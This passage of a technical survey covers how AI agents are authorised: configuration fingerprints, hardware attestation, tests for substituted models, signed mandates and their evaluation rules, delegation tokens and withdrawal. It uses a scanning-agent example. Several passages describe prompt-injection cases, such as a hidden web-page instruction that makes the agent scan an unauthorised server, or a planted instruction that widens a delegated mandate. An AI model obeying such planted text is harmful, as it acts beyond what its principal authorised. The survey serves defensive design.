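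Several proposals would close this gap by binding the credential to a fingerprint of the agent's whole configuration. *Response to Consultation*, which Erik P submitted to the Financial Stability Board as an individual practitioner, describes a scheme in which an issuer approves an agent and puts a hash of its configuration in its credential. The hash covers the model's identifier or weights, the surrounding software, the list of tools and the deployment settings. Whenever the agent attempts a significant action, an enforcement point in front of the tools compares the current fingerprint with the approved one, and any difference invalidates the credential.

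*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests a similar check in a simulation. Just before the agent's model runs, the software compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses the request if anything differs. It identifies each tool by its module and function names, so an edit to a tool that kept both names would presumably pass. The check also runs only once, when a request first enters the group of organisations that use the system, so it would miss a later change to the prompt.

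A fingerprint shows that a prompt has changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake alters the hash just as removing the confirmation rule does, and under Erik P's scheme either change stops the agent until somebody approves the new version. Many prompts also include the current date or newly retrieved documents. Their operators would have to fingerprint only the fixed part, which leaves the rest unchecked.

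If the operator's own software computes the fingerprint, a dishonest operator can run one prompt and send the hash of another. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* avoids this problem because a single program in its simulation both takes the measurements and checks them, but the problem would arise as soon as two separate companies did those jobs.

Specialised hardware offers a way round this. Some processors can isolate a program even from the machine's owner and sign a report of what they loaded, which is called remote attestation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies it to agents in a system called Omega. The user sends a random number, so that the platform can't reuse an old report, and receives signed measurements of the platform. When the agent has finished, Omega adds measurements of the models, the data, the policy, the user's input and the result. The user can then compare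 all of these with the expected values.

Omega can measure only what runs inside it. The company could attest its scanning agent's software and prompt, but the agent sends its model requests to OpenAI, which would have to supply the evidence about the model.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tests one part of such a scheme, the link between a platform's state and a recorded result. The check detected an attacker who kept a valid hardware report but swapped the agent's result. The experiment simulated the hardware and used a stand-in value instead of the hash of a real model, so it shows that the link can work but provides little evidence about the overhead or reliability of measuring a real model. An outsider also could not confirm the result by running the model again, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time.

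### A substituted model

An agent that reaches its model through an intermediary may not get the model it asked for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the provider doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models through each of three services.

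The test relies on behaviour because customers can't inspect the weights. A program called LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a numerical profile and finds the known model with the closest profile. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Three others matched the right model, but their profiles were unusually far from the official one. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

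Zhang and colleagues measured the test's error rate on endpoints they set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest combinations would fail on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. In four of the 11, however, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that switch. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof of it.

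Passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. All three services passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% through Google's own API to about 37% through theirs. The services may have run the right model with different settings. The results don't establish the cause, but people who rely on the answers are affected either way.

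Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found similar variation among ten commercial gateways. They asked 55 questions five times each and trained a classifier to recognise each model from features such as correctness and the number of reasoning steps. The classifier attributed 97% of the official GPT-5 responses to GPT-5. The share was also 97% for one gateway, but only 13% for another.

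Neither test would suit a check before every scan, because each needs a series of questions and a service can change its model after passing. The tests work better as occasional audits, or as grounds for avoiding a supplier. Connecting directly to the provider removes the intermediary, but the customer must still trust the provider about which model answered.

When a shadow API does proxy requests to the real model, the model's provider knows little about the customer, who knows just as little about the model.

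### An authenticated agent under someone else's control

In the last case, nobody copies a key or changes the configuration. The agent scans test-a and receives a page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to scan the supplier's server as well. The model follows the instruction. The process still has its registered properties, the system prompt has the approved hash and the right model is answering. The agent's software signs a fresh, valid proof for the new request.

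Attestation hardware wouldn't help, because it would correctly run the approved software, which would then carry out the attacker's instruction. Otsuka and colleagues use cases like this to argue that current methods authenticate the "container" of identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its "content". By content they mean the model's weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next action.

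This argument describes the standards in use largely correctly, though a SPIRE selector that includes the hash of a container image already covers some of the content. But it groups the weights and a fixed system prompt with whatever leads the agent to its next action. The weights and prompt exist before the agent starts, so software can measure them, and Omega shows how hardware might sign the measurements. What leads the agent to its next action depends on everything the model has read so far, including the page from test-a, which wasn't in the agent's context when anyone checked its identity.

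Better engineering could therefore extend verification to the weights and the prompt, but a hijacked agent would still have valid credentials. In Erik P's own example, an assistant reads a malicious document and attempts a wire transfer. The enforcement point blocks the transfer because payments above a certain size need a person's confirmation. The refusal doesn't depend on the configuration fingerprint. Similarly, knowing exactly which agent sent a request helps the team that runs test-b find the responsible company afterwards, but to decide whether to allow the scan, the team has to compare it with what the company authorised.

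## What a mandate contains and how it decides a request

The team that runs test-b can make that comparison only if the company has recorded its authorisation in a form the team's software can read and check. A mandate is such a record. Companies often rely on substitutes, each of which omits something.

An identity credential shows which agent is calling, but the agent keeps the same identity whether or not anyone has given it work. A permission, as Zhou and Zhang define it, is a rule that allows one specific operation, such as running scans from a certain account, and it may outlast any single job. A mandate covers a particular task and has an end date. An approval is one person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or of an extension to what the agent may do. When the engineer confirms an exploit test on test-b, she gives an approval that the mandate requires.

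Access to a tool is even weaker evidence that a request is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but don't check whether each call is authorised. An agent built this way could scan anything its scanning tool can reach.

A login is the worst substitute for a mandate, because an agent with the engineer's password can do everything she can do. At a November 2026 webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank advised governments to give agents their own time-limited credentials and never let them use a citizen's login.

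### Mandate and representation in law

The word "mandate" comes from law. In Italy, a mandate is a contract in which one person undertakes to perform legal acts for another, the principal. Representation is the power to perform those acts in the principal's name, so that they bind the principal directly. A mandate can exist without representation. A man who buys a painting under such a mandate signs in his own name and owes the seller the price himself. If he also has representation and signs in the principal's name, the principal owes the price.

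Software can't own a painting or pay a debt, so an AI agent's mandate has to include representation, meaning that the agent acts in the principal's name and on her behalf. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a system of signed mandates modelled on this form of the contract. Racioppi proposes reading the principal's signature as a legal act of delegation, but admits that this is not settled doctrine.

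The World Bank uses similar terms. Representation is what entitles one party to act for another, a mandate sets out the particular authority given, and delegation means passing that authority on where the grant permits it. According to Eichholtzer, every grant should record:

- the principal, the grantor and the actor;
- the permitted acts and their limits;
- whether the action is individual or joint;
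- the grant's validity and current status;
- whether the actor can delegate the authority further.

The grantor has a separate entry because a company can't sign anything by itself. In the example, the company is the principal, the director who signs is the grantor and the agent is the actor. Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems can establish each link, and found them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but weak at proving that this person may represent a company. She described the check that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as still "to be built".

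A service can check a grant against its own records or ask an outside authority, as Finnish online services do through Suomi.fi. It can also accept a signed document that the agent carries, without contacting the issuer at the time.

A principal has a further reason to show the service her mandate. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, which can make a principal responsible for acts that a third party reasonably believed she had authorised. If the scanning agent orders a paid test from an outside firm that never saw the mandate's limits, the company might have to pay even though the mandate didn't cover the order. It isn't yet clear how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, but Air Canada lost a Canadian case in which it argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told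 a customer.

### The Mandato model

Racioppi defines a mandate as a tuple, or ordered list, of eight fields:

*M* = (*id*, *P*, *A*, Σ, Γ, *V*, *D*, σ<sub>*P*</sub>)

| Field | Content | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | A unique identifier | A serial number |
| *P* | The principal, tied to a verifiable identity | The company, identified by its digital seal |
| *A* | The agent's keys, deployment fingerprint and model version | The scanning agent, using GPT-6 Cyber |
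| Σ | The scope, a list of tool grants | One grant for scans and one for exploit tests |
| Γ | Conditions on the circumstances, such as time of day or session | Calls must come from the company's own server |
| *V* | The validity window | 48 hours from Monday at 09:00 |
| *D* | The delegation policy | The agent may not issue sub-mandates |
| σ<sub>*P*</sub> | The principal's signature over all the other fields | A signature made with the company's key |

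The tuple has no separate entry for the grantor. If the company signs with its seal, the mandate shows that the company authorised the job but not which director made the decision, so the company would need to record that elsewhere.

Γ can also include a declared purpose, such as "quarterly security test". The software copies this text into every log entry but can't check whether a particular scan serves the purpose.

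Each grant in the scope has four parts:

*g* = (τ, Π, κ, *q*)

Here τ is the tool and Π is a set of limits on the arguments, the values that the agent passes to the tool. The oversight class κ determines whether a matching call runs directly ("auto"), waits for a person ("confirm") or fails ("forbid"). The optional quota *q* caps a rate or a total.

Racioppi deliberately keeps the language for argument limits small. A limit can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, a prefix on certain identifiers, or the presence or absence of an argument. This lets the software evaluate each limit quickly and explain the result in one line. But the company can't write "scan any machine that receives data from test-a", because checking that would require knowledge of the network.

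When the agent makes a call *c*, the software first works out which grants are admissible. A grant is admissible if the mandate's signature verifies, the call falls within *V* and Γ, the tool matches, every argument limit holds and the quota isn't used up. (If the agent received its authority through another agent, the software must verify every mandate in the chain.) The decision δ is then:

- PERMIT, if an admissible grant has κ = auto;
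- ESCALATE, if an admissible grant has κ = confirm;
- DENY, otherwise.

The last line makes refusal the default, so a missing mandate, an unknown tool or a bad signature all lead to DENY. The decision doesn't involve a language model, so an instruction hidden on a web page may change what the agent requests but can't change how the rule treats the request.

Racioppi reports no measurements because the system is still under construction, but the paper sets targets, such as that in at least 95% of automatically permitted calls, the check should add no more than 5% of the tool's median running time. Racioppi also plans to measure how much of what pilot users want to authorise can be expressed in the small language. That measurement matters more than running time for judging whether the model is useful.

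### Five requests from the scanning agent

Suppose the company's mandate contains two grants. The first covers the scanning tool, limits targets to test-a and test-b, has the class "auto" and sets a quota of 200. The second covers the exploit tool, allows the same targets and has the class "confirm".

| Request | Test that settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fortieth scan of test-a, in hour 10 | Every test for the scan grant succeeds | PERMIT |
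| Scan of the payroll server, in hour 10 | The target is not on the list | DENY |
| Exploit test on test-b, in hour 20 | Every test for the exploit grant succeeds, and the class is confirm | ESCALATE |
| Scan of test-a, in hour 49 | The call falls outside *V* | DENY |
| 201st scan, in hour 30 | The quota is used up | DENY |

These results depend on how the company wrote the grants. It put both machines in one scan grant, so they share a quota of 200 scans. If it had written a separate grant for each machine with the same quota, the agent could have run 400 scans without violating either grant.

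The tool's other arguments need limits too. Some scanners have an optional argument that runs scripts against whatever they find, and a script may try to exploit a weakness. A scan with that argument would pass all the tests in the first row, even though it amounts to an exploit test that nobody has confirmed. The company can prevent this by forbidding the argument, but only if whoever writes the grant knows the tool well enough to think of it.

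The check on the target also compares only names, not the machines they refer to. If someone changes the network's directory so that "test-b" leads to the payroll server, the rule will permit the scan. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that, in authorisation checks generally, a correct rule still gives the wrong answer if the software has a wrong description of the resource the call will reach.

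Suppose the agent requests an exploit test in hour 47 and the engineer confirms it in hour 49. The validity window was open when the software held the call for confirmation, but it has closed by the time the call would run. An implementation should therefore evaluate the whole rule again after the engineer confirms.

### When an "auto" and a "forbid" grant both match

People often write a broad rule and then add an exception. Suppose the company instead signs a mandate with a scan grant for every host whose name begins with "test-", again with the class auto. It then learns that test-b is under repair and issues a new version with an extra grant that gives scans of test-b the class forbid. The agent then requests a scan of test-b.

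Both grants are admissible, and one has the class auto. The first line of Racioppi's rule requires only one such grant, so the decision is PERMIT, and the agent scans the machine the company wanted to protect.

The flaw extends beyond this case, because under the rule as printed a forbid grant never changes a decision. If only a forbid grant matches, the decision is DENY, as it would be without the grant. If an auto or confirm grant also matches, the rule permits or escalates the call as though the forbid grant weren't there. Racioppi describes the class as one that leads to outright denial, and so very probably intends a prohibition to override other grants. Software that implemented the printed formula would instead let a matching auto or confirm grant override the prohibition.

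*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, defines a similar format with an explicit order for evaluating grants. If any matching grant has the disposition "forbid", the recipient must deny the request without considering the other grants.

Kroehl's rule can block more than the company intended, because the recipient must also ignore the constraints on the forbid grant. In this format, grants match on the type of action, and details such as amounts and recipients belong in the constraints. If the company wrote "forbid scans" with the constraint "target is test-b", the grant would stop scans of test-a too. The company could perhaps avoid this by making the host part of the action's type, but it would then need a separate grant for each host.

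A simple repair to Racioppi's rule is to check first for any admissible forbid grant and deny the call if one exists. The software would still evaluate the limits on that grant, so a prohibition on test-b would not affect test-a.

The order of auto and confirm is harder to settle. If auto comes first, as it does in the printed rule, a carelessly broad auto grant can bypass a confirmation that someone wanted. But the same order lets the company combine an auto grant for 200 scans with an unlimited confirm grant, so that the agent runs 200 scans by itself and must ask before the 201st. Putting confirm first would send every scan to a person. Kroehl has the recipient use the first listed grant whose constraints all hold. This lets the document's author choose which grant takes priority, but it also means that reordering the grants can change the decision.

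### A delegation token and rules from plain language

South and colleagues propose a way to write the grants starting from ordinary sentences, and a credential that can carry the result to a service.

The credential builds on OpenID Connect, which adds information about the user's identity to OAuth. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers her agent there. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to one token about her and another about the agent. A service that trusts the provider can check who delegated the authority and to which agent. The delegation token should also have an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it. She can add a summary of the agent's goal and limits on its scope.

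This design gives the service the principal's signed limits, which an ordinary access token may not contain. It also lets the identity provider see which services each agent visits. South and colleagues suggest signed credentials that the agent can present without involving the provider and that reveal only the facts a service needs.

South and colleagues separate a scope's limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from its limits on resources ("read this folder"). Formal rules work well for resources, because people can list folders and machines, but badly for open-ended tasks. Plain language can describe a task easily, but terms such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts, so South and colleagues consider it too unreliable to enforce by itself.

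They therefore combine the two. The user writes the limits in plain language, a language model translates them into formal rules about resources, and the user reviews and corrects the rules before they take effect. In the example, the engineer might write, "Scan the test machines, but leave anything finance uses alone," and the model would turn this into a list of permitted hosts. If the company's inventory doesn't show that finance stores reports on test-b, the list will wrongly include that machine, and the engineer will catch the mistake only if she knows about the reports.

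South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss such errors, especially in long policies. They also warn that an attacker might influence the translation through prompt injection, and that rules can become outdated as resources change. They leave testing the translation step to later work.

### How well software derives the scope from a task

Several groups have built and tested systems that derive the limits automatically. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which writes a new policy for each task. A language model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. For each tool, the model writes a rule and a short reason for it. If the task is to answer urgent work emails, the policy might forbid deletion and let the agent send mail only to work addresses.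 Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy.

Conseca's policy model never receives untrusted text such as incoming emails, so an attacker can't use an email to change the policy. But the model also can't write a good policy for a request like "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", because it doesn't receive that email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 hand-written file and email tasks, with five trials. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

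| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The security test used a planted email with a request to forward messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca let the agent forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result is encouraging because the agent completed almost as many tasks with Conseca as with a fixed rule that didn't stop the forwarding. But the experiment tested only one kind of attack and didn't measure whether the policies allowed more than each task needed.

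*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that a hijacked agent could work out what Conseca is likely to allow, then propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid using a language model to choose permissions. Their system starts from the permissions that services already offer through OAuth, which OAuth calls scopes. Each scope covers certain methods, the operations that a program can call. The agent submits its plan as a list of method calls, and the system looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. If *x*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 when the system selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, it minimises

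Σ<sub>*v*</sub> cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>*v*</sub>

on condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. The user then approves any permissions the agent doesn't already have.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking language models to pick the scopes. They generated about 2,600 synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, chose the same minimal permissions as MiniScope in 70–83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20–34%. The comparison counts MiniScope's own answer as correct, so it measures how often models pick a set of permissions that is insufficient or not minimal by MiniScope's definition. It doesn't test whether that definition is a good one.

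Zhu and colleagues also found six existing connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions that covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on their attitude to security.

MiniScope can't express the example mandate, because a scope such as "scan" doesn't specify hosts. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only the arguments of a permitted call.

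A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compared permissions by the operations they allow, using tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu built tasks from these tables and looked for those where several grants were each sufficient and minimal, but none allowed only a subset of the operations another allowed. About 30–33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, met this condition, as did 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. These percentages don't measure how often real agents meet the problem, because Xu generated the tasks.

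In one of Xu's examples, either of two permissions is enough to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The first covers 286 methods, including some that can change data, while the second covers 565 methods but is read-only. MiniScope's cost measure would rank the first as better because it covers fewer methods, but a company worried about damage to its data would choose the second. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

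PAuth, the system described in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), goes further by authorising individual operations with their arguments. The user submits a task, and each service independently translates it into the exact call it expects. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi of that balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and asks the user about one of $101.

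On a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built themselves, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. They assume that the user's task is unambiguous and that each service has a language model able to translate it correctly. Both are strong assumptions. A perfect score on clear tasks is little evidence of how PAuth would handle an ambiguous request such as "check the test machines thoroughly".

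These systems' results can't be ranked because each group measured something different. Surapani and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, the principle that an agent should have no more authority than its task requires. They want tests to measure false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system stops.

### Whether users can foresee the agent's plan

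All these methods face the objection that a principal can't authorise steps that nobody knows about yet. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is hard to avoid because an agent often discovers which resource or tool it needs only after seeing some results. While scanning test-a, for example, the agent may learn that the machine keeps its passwords on another server, test-c. Checking test-c could be the most useful next step, but the mandate doesn't mention it. A narrow mandate stops the agent there, while one broad enough to cover anything it might discover gives a hijacked agent the same freedom.

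PAuth addresses part of the objection. The user in the Citi example doesn't know the amount when she submits the task, but she has specified how to calculate it, and the service can check the calculation. This works when the task determines the steps, but it doesn't help with test-c, because the engineer's request contains no formula from which test-c could be derived.

Another response is to set a ceiling on the agent's authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that predicts the most authority a coding agent will need for a task and fixes that as the ceiling before the agent reads any of the project's files. Text planted in the files therefore can't raise the ceiling, but the agent also can't get more authority when the files reveal a legitimate need that CapScope failed to predict.

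Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The principal first permits limited exploration, and the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan within the authority it already has. If it finds none, it asks for a specific extension. The engineer would receive a request to add test-c, along with the reason, and could refuse it without stopping the rest of the job. This seems the best answer for exploratory work, because she decides about test-c when she knows why it matters. However, it interrupts her more often, and South and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

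The choice of plan also affects how much authority the agent needs. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can write a report either by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. MiniScope would find the smallest permissions for whichever plan the agent submitted, even if the other plan needed far less. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare adequate plans before requesting authority. The agent should first look for an adequate plan π whose required authority *A*(π) is within the authority *G* already granted, so that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

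The principal can also decide in advance how the agent may respond to new instructions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a manager's task list, which an agent may follow within a bounded set of actions. The engineer could let the scanning agent act on such a list as long as each item only requires scanning test-a or test-b. If someone added the payroll server to the list, the agent would still need her approval to scan it.

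## How a mandate is passed on, tied to one transaction and withdrawn

The example mandate forbids the scanning agent to issue mandates of its own, so the agent has to do the whole job itself. A company might prefer to split the work among several agents, each of which needs enough authority for its part. Suppose the company signs a new mandate that permits this and names a coordinating agent. The coordinating agent passes the scanning to the scanning agent, which starts a short-lived helper for test-b.

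Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but may never widen it. The three mandates might look like this:

| Holder | Tools | Scans | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | scan, exploit test, write report | 200 | Wednesday 09:00 |
| Scanning agent | scan, write report | 120 | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Helper | scan | 20 | Monday 12:00 |

When the helper sends a request, the scanning tool checks the signatures on all three mandates and then compares each mandate with the one above it. Let *T* be the set of tools, *n* the number of scans and *t* the deadline. A step from parent to child is valid only if

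*T*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *T*<sub>parent</sub>, *n*<sub>child</sub> ≤ *n*<sub>parent</sub> and *t*<sub>child</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>parent</sub>.

Suppose a planted instruction misleads the scanning agent into signing a mandate that also gives the helper the exploit tool. The scanning agent's own list contains only "scan" and "write report", so the first condition fails and the service rejects the chain, even though the signature is genuine and the coordinating agent could have passed that tool on. The service would also reject a mandate for 150 scans or one that ran until Thursday.

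The mandate's other terms must also carry over at each handover. If a child mandate changes the exploit test from "confirm" to "auto", it widens the agent's authority even though the list of tools stays the same. Ibrahim and Li treat a delegation as a contract whose conditions software evaluates at run time, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". A format that records only tools and budgets would lose such conditions at the first handover.

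The rule compares each child mandate only with its parent, so the coordinating agent could issue two mandates for 120 scans each. Both would pass, and together they would allow 240 scans. As with two copies of one agent, some component has to keep a shared count.

### Four ways to carry the chain

OAuth handles delegation through token exchange. The scanning agent sends its token to the authorisation server and requests a new one for the helper. The server can narrow the scope and return a token with separate claims for the user and the actor, here the engineer and the helper. The server stays in control, but the agents depend on it for every handover. Ibrahim and Li add that a long chain needs several nested tokens and that each token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it.

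The token exchange standard lets a server nest earlier actors inside the current actor's claim, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) overstates the problem when it says that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain of authorisation. But the nesting is optional, and services that follow the standard ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. *AIP* makes a stronger criticism that an agent can't narrow its own token without the server, and that servers in different organisations must already have an arrangement to trust each other.

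Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder add a restriction. They use an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes a code for the token's identifier. Each new restriction *c* uses the previous code as its key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, *id*), *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>), *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>).

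The scanning agent adds *c*<sub>2</sub> and gives the helper only *s*<sub>2</sub>. To remove *c*<sub>2</sub>, the helper would need *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it can't work out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. However, a service needs *k* to check the result, and anyone with *k* can also create new tokens. Sharing *k* may be acceptable inside one company, but giving it to every outside service would be reckless.

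Biscuit replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each holder appends a signed block of restrictions written in Datalog, a small logic language. A request has to satisfy the restrictions in every block, so a later block can only reduce authority. Biscuit is only a token format and doesn't specify how a service identifies the agents in the chain.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit to fill that gap. It identifies a long-lived agent by a web address and a temporary helper by its public key. Each delegation must state its purpose, and the first block limits how many delegations may follow. The last agent can add a record of the result and the cost. In Prakash's example, an orchestrator with $5 passes 50 cents and two tools to a research agent. The research agent passes 10 cents and one tool to a helper, which reports spending 3 cents. Because the helper reports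 on its own work, its signature shows who made the claim but not that the claim is true. The budgets are only ceilings, and AIP leaves other software to add up the spending.

| Format | Who can narrow the authority | What a service needs to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The authorisation server | The server's public key, or an answer from the server | Organisations need a prior arrangement between servers |
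| Macaroons | Any holder | The issuer's secret key | A service that can check tokens can also forge them |
| Biscuit | Any holder | The issuer's public key | It doesn't establish who the agents are |
| AIP | Any holder | The public keys of the agents that signed | It offers little means of withdrawal before expiry |

Prakash tested AIP's attenuation by trying 100 times to add tools, raise a budget or extend an expiry time. The Python and Rust versions both rejected every attempt. In a broader test of 600 attempts across six kinds of attack, AIP again rejected every attempt. Plain signed tokens stopped four kinds, or 67% of the attempts, but missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without a stated purpose. A plain token has no field for either, so this part of the comparison mostly confirms that AIP enforces its own rules.

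The checks were also fast. Verifying a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In ten runs with two agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, passing on and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds on average, or 0.086% of the total time. Prakash ran everything on a single machine, so these times don't include the wait to fetch an unfamiliar agent's key over the internet.

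None of these formats helps to choose the right authority. As Zhou and Zhang point out, cryptography can stop later agents from expanding a permission, but a language model may have selected the original permission.

### When two organisations use different scopes

The subset check requires parent and child to use the same vocabulary. Suppose the scanning agent belongs to a contractor. The company's mandate permits "scan", and the contractor's mandate for the helper permits "host discovery" and "service probe". An engineer might regard both as scans, but software that compares the names would find no match and reject a legitimate chain. Looser matching could wrongly accept "scan and exploit" as a kind of scan.

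Two companies can also use the same name for different permissions. One may define "scan" to include scripts that try to exploit a weakness, while the other excludes them. A mandate to scan that passes from the second company to the first would then permit those scripts, even though its text had not changed.

Biscuit avoids some of these comparisons because a request must satisfy every block separately. The service still has to know what each restriction means, and Prakash notes that two organisations using plain Biscuit tokens have no standard way to work together. AIP standardises the form of the common checks, but the parties must still agree on which actions a name such as "tool:search" covers.

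Zhou and Zhang demand more broadly that a restriction keep its meaning whenever it passes from one system to another. For example, a limit on who may receive a report should also bind any agent that helps with the report and any tool that sends it. A general credential for sending mail would not carry this limit.

AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the part of Google's Agent Payments Protocol that defines mandates, sensibly requires a service to treat any restriction it doesn't recognise as failed. The service can then return an error that lets the agent ask the user to approve the action directly. AP2 also recommends that whoever defines a new kind of restriction include their own domain in its name, so that two organisations don't use the same name for different things. Under these rules, legitimate requests will fail until both sides support the same restrictions.

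### Withdrawing a mandate

On Monday at 11:00 the company discovers that test-b holds customer data and wants the helper to stop at once. The helper's signed mandate remains valid for another hour, and the company cannot erase every copy of it.

AIP uses short-lived tokens, usually lasting under an hour, and the issuer replaces them while the work continues. To withdraw authority, the issuer stops issuing new ones. This needs very little infrastructure, but the helper could still use all its remaining scans before its token expires. AIP also allows an operator to publish a list of withdrawn keys, but neither version of the software checks it.

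A status list works faster. The issuer publishes the current status of many mandates in one signed file, and each mandate contains its position in that file. The service downloads the file and looks up the mandate's entry. One download covers many requests, and the issuer doesn't learn which mandate the service checks.

Services usually keep a copy of the list to save time. If the issuer publishes every five minutes and the scanning tool keeps its copy for ten, a withdrawn mandate could still work for almost fifteen minutes. A chain makes this worse because every mandate in it has its own status.

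GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, recommends setting an explicit limit on how old status information may be. The limit should depend on how fast the agent acts, whether anyone can reverse the action and what recourse the victim has. Somebody has to bear the loss if an agent acts on a withdrawn mandate before the service learns of the withdrawal. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) would accept a stored copy of the status information for some transactions and require a live query for riskier ones. In the example, the scanning tool could use a ten-minute-old list for an ordinary scan but query the issuer before an exploit test.

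### Agents with more than one source of authority

Withdrawal is more complicated when two agents have delegated to the same helper. Suppose an operations agent with its own valid mandate has also authorised the helper to scan test-b. If the security department withdraws the scanning agent's delegation, should the helper stop?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, say that it should continue as long as one valid path of authority remains. They represent agents as points in a graph *G* and each delegation as an arrow. Let reach(*G*) be the agents that can be reached by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as the company. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should then stop exactly the agents in

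reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

These are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have no path to it afterwards. The helper still has a path through the operations agent, so it isn't among them. But if that path carries only permission to scan, the helper should lose any other permissions it received from the scanning agent. The system therefore has to do the calculation separately for each permission.

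A simpler method that stops the helper and every agent below it interrupts work that the operations agent properly authorised. One that stops only agents in the company's own records misses a contractor's agent whose sole authority came through the helper.

When processing several withdrawals at once, software has to remove all the withdrawn arrows before it looks for surviving paths. If the company withdraws both delegations to the helper, and the software computes the two results separately and then combines them, the helper will keep running, because each withdrawal alone leaves the other path in place.

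Liu and colleagues tested the rule on recorded runs of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. VERA computed the correct result in all 500 runs. In 320 cases, it kept a properly authorised agent active that would have been cut off by stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation. Because the researchers chose the 25 combinations, the results don't show how often agents in companies have more than one source of authority.

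The rule also suits only policies where one approval is enough. If an exploit test needs approval from both departments, the helper should lose that permission as soon as either withdraws, even if the path from the other survives. VERA also doesn't specify how every service learns of a withdrawal, so it can determine who should lose authority but can't prevent a service from using an old list.

### From consent to receipt in AP2

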